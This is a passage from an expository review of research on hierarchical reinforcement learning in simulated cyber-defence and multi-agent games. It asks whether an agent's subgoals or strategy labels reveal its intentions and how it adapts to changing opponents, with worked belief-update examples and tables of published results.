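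On the largest network, three of the six planners produced identical figures on all three measures of defence. Either they selected the same subnetworks, or they selected different ones and the executor took the same actions anyway. The totals don't show which of these happened, but a log of the subgoals could. The other three planners gave different results, so the planner's choice had some effect on the executor's actions.

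The same study shows that a good subgoal for one executor can be a bad one for another. When Llama-3.3-70B both planned and executed on the smallest network, the attacker succeeded on 0.10% of steps, down from 16.45%. Llama had been the worst of the six planners with the learned executor, but in both roles it gave the best or nearly the best defence. The researchers conclude that a language model used only as the planner brings limited gains on larger networks, and that good execution is important for turning its choices into effective defence. Testing a learned planner with a language model as executor would help to isolate what each level contributes, but the researchers leave this to future work.

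### Subgoals inside an undivided network

A flat agent that can cross a maze as though it had subgoals may represent those subgoals somewhere in its network. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found good evidence of this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in recordings of other agents. Those agents visited coloured locations in a particular order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

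The researchers first tested whether a simple classifier could be trained to identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activations in the grid world. The classifier became more accurate as the model saw more of an agent's movements. Its accuracy also rose from the early layers to the middle ones and stayed high through the end of the network.

To find out whether the subgoals were also effective, they trained a small controller for each one. A controller alters the activations at one layer, according to

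e ← e + U e

where e is the list of activations and U is a matrix belonging to that subgoal. Switching on the controllers one after another made the model visit the locations in orders, and in longer sequences, that it had never met in training. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network. Near the end, the subgoal was still easy to read, but altering the activations there steered the model less well. This fits the idea that the later layers turn a subgoal that has already formed into individual movements. For an analyst, it means that the best place to read a strategy may be a poor place to test whether it controls anything.

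Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce the controllers and to decide when to switch between them. It switches using a gate that mixes the old controller with a new one, keeping the old one when the gate is closed (near 0) and replacing it when the gate is open (near 1). The gate learned to stay closed most of the time and to open almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoal, although training never directly rewarded infrequent switching.

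Training also penalised the metacontroller for passing information down, and the researchers varied the weight of this penalty. With the original model frozen, a wide range of penalty weights produced switches that matched the true subgoals. When they trained both networks together, most penalty weights produced only one switch, at the start, which is a form of option collapse. The lower network then has to handle the whole task itself, as in the CAGE-4 attacker. Both versions minimised the same objective, so a low value doesn't show that the upper level has learned anything useful.

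The frozen version helped with new tasks that gave a single reward for completing a whole sequence. The original model had roughly a one in a million chance of completing the sequence by choosing its actions at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on these tasks, but reinforcement learning that chose among the metacontroller's subgoals succeeded.

This is the strongest case for strategic layers that nobody designed, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on them when it acts unaided. The controllers can steer the model by changing its activations in a certain way, but the researchers trained them to produce that behaviour, so the model may not use the same pattern on its own. A stricter test would erase only the pattern that the classifier reads and check whether the model loses track of its subgoal. The tasks also consisted of clear subgoals in sequence, and the researchers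 warn that the setting was a controlled one. The behaviour of an adversary whose aims overlap or gradually merge may be harder to separate into strategy and tactics.

### Before reading a subgoal as an intention

When a planner issues a network zone as a subgoal, an analyst may want to say that the adversary "intends" to reach that zone. This claim needs evidence that the subgoal changes the adversary's actions in the way its label implies, not just that it changes them. One fair way to check is to have a colleague predict, from the label alone, which actions will become more likely when the subgoal changes from one zone to another, before running the test. An executor that responds strongly but in a way unrelated to the label would fail. The analyst could still use its subgoals, but would have to rename them to describe their actual effects.

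Each part of a subgoal needs its own test. The attackers' subgoals consist of a tactic, a zone and a risk level, and the zone might determine where the executor goes while the risk level has no effect. Scrambling all three together would still show a large effect, and the analyst might then wrongly describe the adversary as cautious based on the risk level. The effect can also depend on the situation, since a subgoal may steer the executor early in an attack, when many actions are possible, but make no difference once only one move is sensible.

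Even an effective and correctly labelled subgoal may hardly count as an intention. A planner might issue "operational zone" in every game, whatever happens, whereas "intention" suggests that it selects the zone because of what the agent can gain there. To test this, the analyst can change the situation rather than the subgoal, for example by removing everything of value from the zone, and see whether the planner eventually selects another. Some planners will need further training before they respond, and a defender that changes during the adversary's training complicates the test.

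All these tests require access to the agent, so an analyst can't run them on an attacker known only from recordings.

A log of subgoals that don't control the actions can still have some use. If the planner and the executor respond to the same features of the network, the subgoal may predict the next actions quite well, which may be enough for a defender who only wants a warning. But the prediction will fail as soon as the two levels respond differently to something new, and feeding the planner false information would not divert the attack.

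## Whether layered models capture adaptation

A log of an adversary's subgoals can be a good guide to its behaviour as long as neither the adversary nor its opponent changes. If the adversary meets a different opponent, gains a new ability or trains further, the analyst has to decide whether the old labels still apply. The log may show the change clearly, make it look like a switch between familiar strategies, or not show it at all.

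Adaptation is a change of behaviour in response to a changed opponent or environment. It can have several causes, and a defender needs to know which one applies, because an adversary that only chooses among three strategies is easier to prepare for than one that is still learning.

### Four causes of the same change

A player in Running With Scissors that switches from gathering rock to gathering paper may be following a fixed policy in new situations. For example, a player whose only rule is to walk to the nearest full tile will gather rock in one part of the grid and paper in another.

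The player may instead be switching between strategies it already has. Or it may be using its memory of the current game, such as having found the scissors tiles empty. Memory often triggers a switch, as it does in OPRE, but it can also adjust an agent's behaviour gradually without any list of strategies. Finally, further training may have changed the player's parameters, the numbers in its network that determine its policy. Agents usually gain new ways of playing through such training.

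| Cause | Does the change still occur with frozen parameters? | Does it still occur with the memory cleared? | Against a held-out opponent | When an old opponent returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy in new situations | Yes | Yes | Plays by the same rule | Old behaviour returns with the old situations |
| Switching | Yes | Yes, unless the choice relies on memory | Uses an existing strategy, even if none works | Old strategy returns quickly |
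| Memory | Yes | No, until the agent has seen enough again | May improve within a game | Agent infers the opponent again |
| Further training | No | Yes | May improve over many games | Agent may have forgotten how to respond |

An analyst with access to the agent can first show it the same situation before and after the opponent changes. If the agent's action probabilities are the same both times, its policy is the same and only its surroundings differ. If the probabilities change, the analyst can freeze the agent's parameters, repeat the change of opponent, and then clear the agent's memory partway through a game. The opponent should change without warning, because an agent that receives a label for each opponent can pick a strategy without inferring anything.

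Even a fixed policy can look adaptive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it seems friendly to an opponent that cooperates and hostile to one that defects. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classes this strategy as stationary because its choices depend on past moves and not on the time at which it makes them. An analyst who labelled the friendly and hostile periods as two strategies would wrongly record a change of strategy.

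An agent with a memory and frozen parameters follows a fixed rule that takes in everything it has seen. Whether a change in its behaviour counts as adaptation depends on whether the analyst treats that history as part of the situation.

An opponent can also change strategy without the change being visible. If it moves from Tit-for-Tat to cooperating unconditionally, a player that always cooperates will notice no difference. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an algorithm, R-max#, that guards against this by returning to situations it has not tried recently. An analyst with only recordings can't do the same, so a strategy label may stay the same only because nothing in the recordings would have exposed a change.

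### Models that expect an opponent to switch

An analyst who models an adversary faces much the same problem as an agent that has to play against it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with an opponent that may change:

- Ignore: treat the opponent as fixed.
- Forget: give recent experience more weight than old experience.
- Respond to target opponents: prepare in advance for particular opponents or types of opponent.
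- Learn opponent models: build a model of the opponent and revise it after a change.
- Theory of mind: assume that the opponent is modelling the agent in return.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also distinguish three types of opponent: those that never change, those that change slowly, by a limited amount at each step, and those that can change abruptly. A model with a fixed list of strategies belongs with the methods that target known opponents. It handles abrupt changes well if the opponent switches to another strategy on the list. If the opponent adds a strategy, they expect such methods to respond poorly after most changes. Theory-of-mind methods have the same problem, because their designers also have to specify the basic strategies in advance.

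A clear example of the targeted approach comes from Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*. Their agent has a library of policies that it learned earlier, and it meets a new task of unknown type. One of their motivating cases is a base station that sends drones to look for poachers in a wildlife reserve. The poachers will leave before the station can learn a new policy, so it has to pick a good existing one quickly. In each episode, the agent:

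1. picks a policy, using its current belief about the type of task and a model of how well each policy does on each known type
2. follows that policy for the whole episode
3. receives a signal that carries information about the task, such as its score
4. updates its belief.

The update is

β_t(x) ∝ P(σ_t | x, π_t) β_{t−1}(x)

where β_t(x) is the probability of type x after episode t, σ_t is the signal and π_t is the policy that the agent used. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the agent rescales the results until they add up to 1.

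If the types are an opponent's strategies, this belief is the strategic layer of the opponent model. The agent adapts only by choosing among the policies in its library. Rosman and colleagues measure success by regret, the shortfall from the best policy in that library. An agent could therefore have zero regret and still lose every game if nothing in its library suits the opponent.

The types also depend on the library. Rosman and colleagues put two tasks in the same type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same on both. An opponent's new strategy can therefore get the same label as an old one if each of the agent's existing policies does about as well against the new strategy as against the old, even if a policy outside the library would do much better against one of them.

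Opponents that learn may change gradually as well as suddenly. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett observes that most earlier work on deep multi-agent learning dealt with only one kind of change, and introduces the Switching Agent Model, which combines a model of the opponent with deep reinforcement learning to handle both.

*Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) objects that methods which relearn a policy after detecting a change, including one that Everett and Roberts published in 2018, still need the opponent to keep the same policy while they model it. The paper makes a similar objection to meta-learning, which trains an agent to adjust quickly to new opponents. The opponents in that work also change in distinct steps and stay the same in between, whereas an adversary that trains continuously keeps changing.

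### A belief over three strategies

To see what goes wrong, suppose an analyst models a player in Running With Scissors as having one of three strategies (rock, paper or scissors), all equally likely at the start. Under each strategy, the player picks up the matching resource with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The model uses the same kind of update as Rosman and colleagues' agent, but after every pickup instead of every episode.

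After two rocks, rock has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while paper and scissors each have 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability of rock is 0.64 / 0.66, or about 0.97. The table shows what happens if the player then gathers three papers.

| Pickups so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Two rocks, one paper | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Two rocks, two papers | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.008 |
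| Two rocks, three papers | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.002 |

If the player has really switched from rock to paper, the model has done its job within three pickups.

Now suppose the player alternates between rock and paper from the start, a fixed strategy that isn't on the list. The belief returns to a tie between rock and paper after each paper, and rises to about 0.88 for rock after each rock from the second onwards. An analyst reading the strategic layer would see an opponent that repeatedly shifted towards rock and then back, although the player never changed its strategy.

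The belief cannot show that the strategy is new, because the update only compares the listed strategies with one another, and rescaling makes their probabilities add up to 1 even when none of them fits. A separate check would reveal the problem, since a true rock collector would gather ten or fewer rocks in 20 pickups only about 0.3% of the time. The analyst therefore needs to check both which strategy is leading and how well it explains the behaviour.

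A wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong response. After three rocks and three papers, the alternating player holds (4, 4, 1), and paper is the best resource to hold against it. A defender who acted on the wavering belief would gather paper throughout, because paper beats rock and only ties with paper. Holding (1, 5, 1), the defender would score about 40 under the game's scoring rule.

Making the model quicker to detect switches would lower this defender's score. The simple update reacts slowly after a long steady period, since it takes 20 papers to cancel out 20 rocks. One remedy is to assume that the player has a 0.1 chance of moving to one of the other two strategies before each pickup. Two papers then raise the probability of paper to about 0.79, even after a long run of rocks.

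Against the alternating player, however, the revised belief flips at every pickup between about 0.73 for rock and about 0.73 for paper. A defender who followed it would alternate between gathering paper and scissors, end up with an inventory like (1, 3, 3) and earn about 24.

A model that starts afresh in each game can make gradual change look like a sudden switch. Suppose a player starts by gathering rock 80% of the time and shifts slightly after each game, until 50 games later it gathers paper 80% of the time. The model will label most of the early games rock and most of the late ones paper, with mixed labels in the middle.

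Some methods can add new strategies to their list. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe RL-CD, which keeps a partial model of each environment it has met and starts a new one when none fits. This could help with the alternating player, but only if the new model can represent the pattern. A model that stores only the frequency of each resource would add a strategy of "half rock, half paper" and treat the strict alternation as random. The designer also has to decide how poor the fit must be before the method adds a strategy. Too strict a threshold will create spurious strategies from ordinary variation, while too lax a threshold will cause new strategies to be classed under old labels.

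### Changing the defences during an attacker's training

Goel and colleagues tested adaptation by changing the defences in their 12-node network while a deep Q-learning attacker was training. They compared three conditions, each lasting 20 episodes of 1,500 steps. The first had no defender. In the second, a defender restored each compromised node with probability 0.3. In the third, a defender disabled the attacker's best-performing action twice, first a reconnaissance probe after about 15,000 training batches and then a type of network connection after about 21,000.

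| Defence | Average TD error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fell from about 0.013 to 0.001 by batch 3,000, then rose to 0.002–0.003 | Levelled off at about 470 by episode 5 |
| Random restoration | Stayed at 0.003–0.006 and kept fluctuating | 60% to 70% of the undefended level |
| Two patches | Rose about sevenfold at the first patch and less at the second, then quickly returned to normal | Close to the undefended level, with brief dips |

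The attacker kept training throughout the experiment. Goel and colleagues describe it as improving through changes to its parameters, without explicit memory of past episodes, so the experiment is about adaptation by further training. It is less clear how much the attacker had to learn. It may have learned only that one action no longer worked, since once training lowers the Q-value of a disabled action, the attacker switches to the next-best one.

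Goel and colleagues interpret the quick recovery as a successful reorganisation of the policy. They think the second spike was smaller because the attacker had already diversified its actions. But reward may also have held up because the attacker never much needed the disabled actions. An action can have a high value without being essential, especially if another action leads to the same machines. Running a frozen copy of the attacker in the patched network would help separate these explanations. If the copy's reward collapsed while the attacker still in training recovered, the gap would measure the contribution of continued training. If the copy did almost as well, the attacker could do without the disabled actions.

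The TD error marked the moment of each patch far better than reward did, so it is a useful alert for developers. But it is a tactical signal and doesn't show what the attacker will pursue instead.

For this experiment, Goel and colleagues report the TD error and the reward, but not the early and late phases from their strategic level. Those phases would have been hard to interpret, because the share of compromised nodes separates them, and the restoring defender directly lowers that share. The attacker could therefore fall back from the late phase to the early one without changing its strategy. It could also change its strategy and remain in the same phase, for example by finding another way into the same machines after a patch.

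### Retraining only the strategic layer

A layered agent allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can choose which layer learns. In *Evaluating Adaptation Performance of Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van Stralen, Kim and colleagues did this with a grid-based capture-the-flag game between two teams of four. They first trained separate policies for attacking, scouting and defending, each with its own reward. They then froze these policies and trained a controller to assign one to each player as the game went on.

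Once the controller had learned the game, the researchers changed the speed or strength of the opposing players, or both, and retrained only the controller. They compared the result with a flat team that could retrain its whole policy. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell immediately after the change, and the win rate after retraining. A negative fall means the win rate rose. Each figure is the mean of four runs.

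| Change in the opponents | Immediate fall, layered / flat | Final win rate, layered / flat |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 7.8 / 15.7 | 68.1% / 69.8% |
| Faster and weaker | 4.5 / 13.4 | 75.2% / 77.5% |
| Faster and stronger | 25.5 / 32.4 | 58.0% / 56.8% |
| Weaker | 6.1 / −5.5 | 83.8% / 85.8% |
| Stronger | −0.3 / 11.7 | 83.7% / 92.4% |
| Slower | −4.7 / 3.0 | 80.9% / 87.9% |
| Slower and weaker | 12.1 / 16.1 | 89.1% / 77.7% |
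| Slower and stronger | −1.7 / 18.2 | 78.0% / 85.2% |

The layered team coped better at first in seven of the eight cases, but the flat team ended with the higher win rate in six. The layered team settled at its new level sooner than the flat team in four cases and later in two. In the other two, retraining did not lift it above its level just after the change.

The two columns of results measure different kinds of adaptation. The immediate fall comes before any retraining, so it shows how a fixed agent handles new situations. The layered team may have done better there because its controller already selected different policies as the game changed, or because its policies were robust after training on a wider variety of maps than the flat team. Both teams won less often at first when their opponents became slower and weaker, which suggests their play was closely tuned to the original opponents.

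After retraining, the layered team improved by switching better between policies. The controller was the only part that could learn, so further training changed the rule for choosing a policy but left the team with its original ways of attacking, scouting and defending. The adaptation was therefore almost certain to appear in the strategic layer, and it showed clearly there as a shift in the mix of assigned policies after the change.

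The flat team is the harder test for a layered description. To describe its behaviour, Van Stralen and colleagues calculated how much reward it would have earned for attacking, scouting and defending. The proportions among the three stayed nearly constant through the change, though they caution that these are not directly comparable with the controller's choices. Yet the flat team improved with retraining in all eight cases. If the proportions are a fair guide, much of that improvement was tactical and did not show up in the three strategic labels.

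Van Stralen and colleagues attribute the layered team's lower final win rates to its frozen policies, which were not ideal for the new opponents. Letting those policies learn might raise the win rate, but the researchers warn that the policies could then become too similar or fit the new opponents too closely. The labels could also lose their meaning, because a policy that began as "defend" might do something else after enough retraining.

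The controller's log may also record a change later than it happened. The researchers let the controller assign a new policy only when its confidence passed a threshold, and they expect confidence to drop sharply in unfamiliar conditions. The controller would therefore switch policies less often just after a change, when an analyst would most want to see its response.

All the opponents followed hand-written rules, and only their speed and strength changed. The experiment therefore shows how a learned team adapts to stronger or weaker opponents, but not how it would perform against an adversary that was also learning.

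### Giving attackers new actions

A new type of action is harder for a strategic description to capture, because it may allow a plan that nobody has labelled. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) added two actions to the simulated network from CAGE Challenge 2. One disrupts a machine's services, and the other breaks into a machine with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. They trained attackers with neither action, with each one alone and with both.

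The researchers wrote a behaviour tree to guide the training. This is a diagram that breaks a task into stages and sets the conditions for moving between them. In versions with the disruptive action, the attacker first had to disrupt three machines as a distraction. It then had to move from the users' machines to the servers, reach the operational server and keep disrupting the critical service there. The attacker earned reward for progress through the tree. In the full method, its policy also received the current stage as an input, which gave it a readable strategic layer.

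The attackers faced two trained defenders whose policies were fixed. Cardiffuni has one policy for each of the challenge's two scripted attackers and uses a hand-written rule to choose between them. KEEP uses a single policy designed to work on networks of different shapes. The figures show the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted the critical service. The two scripted attackers never disrupted it.

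| Defender | New actions | Attacker with the challenge's own reward | Attacker with the tree's reward | Attacker with the tree's reward and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiffuni | None | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Cardiffuni | Disruption | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Cardiffuni | Stealth | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cardiffuni | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Disruption | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
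| KEEP | Stealth | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Cardiffuni shows the limits of switching between policies. It had only two to choose from, and it stopped both attackers it had prepared for but lost to a third, a learned attacker that used no new actions. KEEP withstood the same test, but its network is also different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Cardiffuni's weakness came from having so few policies.

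For the attackers, most of the benefit came from the tree's reward. Adding the stage as an input made little difference to the results in the table, which come from the best of four training runs. It helped more during training with both new actions, where the full method's average success against KEEP ended 14.5% higher. An attacker can therefore do nearly as well without a strategic input, but these results don't show whether the full version relies on that input. Potteiger and colleagues could test this by scrambling the stage, as other researchers did with the CAGE-4 attacker's subgoals.

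Of the two new actions, only disruption has its own stage in the tree, which the researchers added because they knew about the action. An analyst with the old tree would have no label for that part of the attack. The stealthy action needs no new stage, since the attacker still moves from the users' machines to the servers and then to the operational server. Against KEEP, this tactical change raised the full method's success from 0 to 0.71, but a log of stages would record only an attacker getting further along a route already in the tree.

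The defender shows the study's clearest adaptation. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripted ones. With both new actions available, the learned attacker's success fell from 0.63 to 0, and KEEP's average score improved from −894.1 to −39.7. With the stealthy action alone, the attacker's success fell from 0.71 to 0.08. KEEP adapted through further training, and it has no strategic layer in which the change could have appeared.

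The retrained KEEP did only slightly worse than before against the scripted attackers, with scores falling from −14.9 and −16.8 to between −17.8 and −24.9. But retraining still included those attackers, so the result doesn't show that KEEP would remember an opponent it had stopped meeting. It also doesn't show how KEEP would do against an attacker trained to beat the retrained version, the kind of opponent that defeated every defended Go program.

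The researchers left Cardiffuni out of the retraining because its hand-written rule would have needed substantial changes. Cardiffuni chooses between two policies, so adapting it to the new attacker would have required training a third and writing a rule for recognising when to use it.
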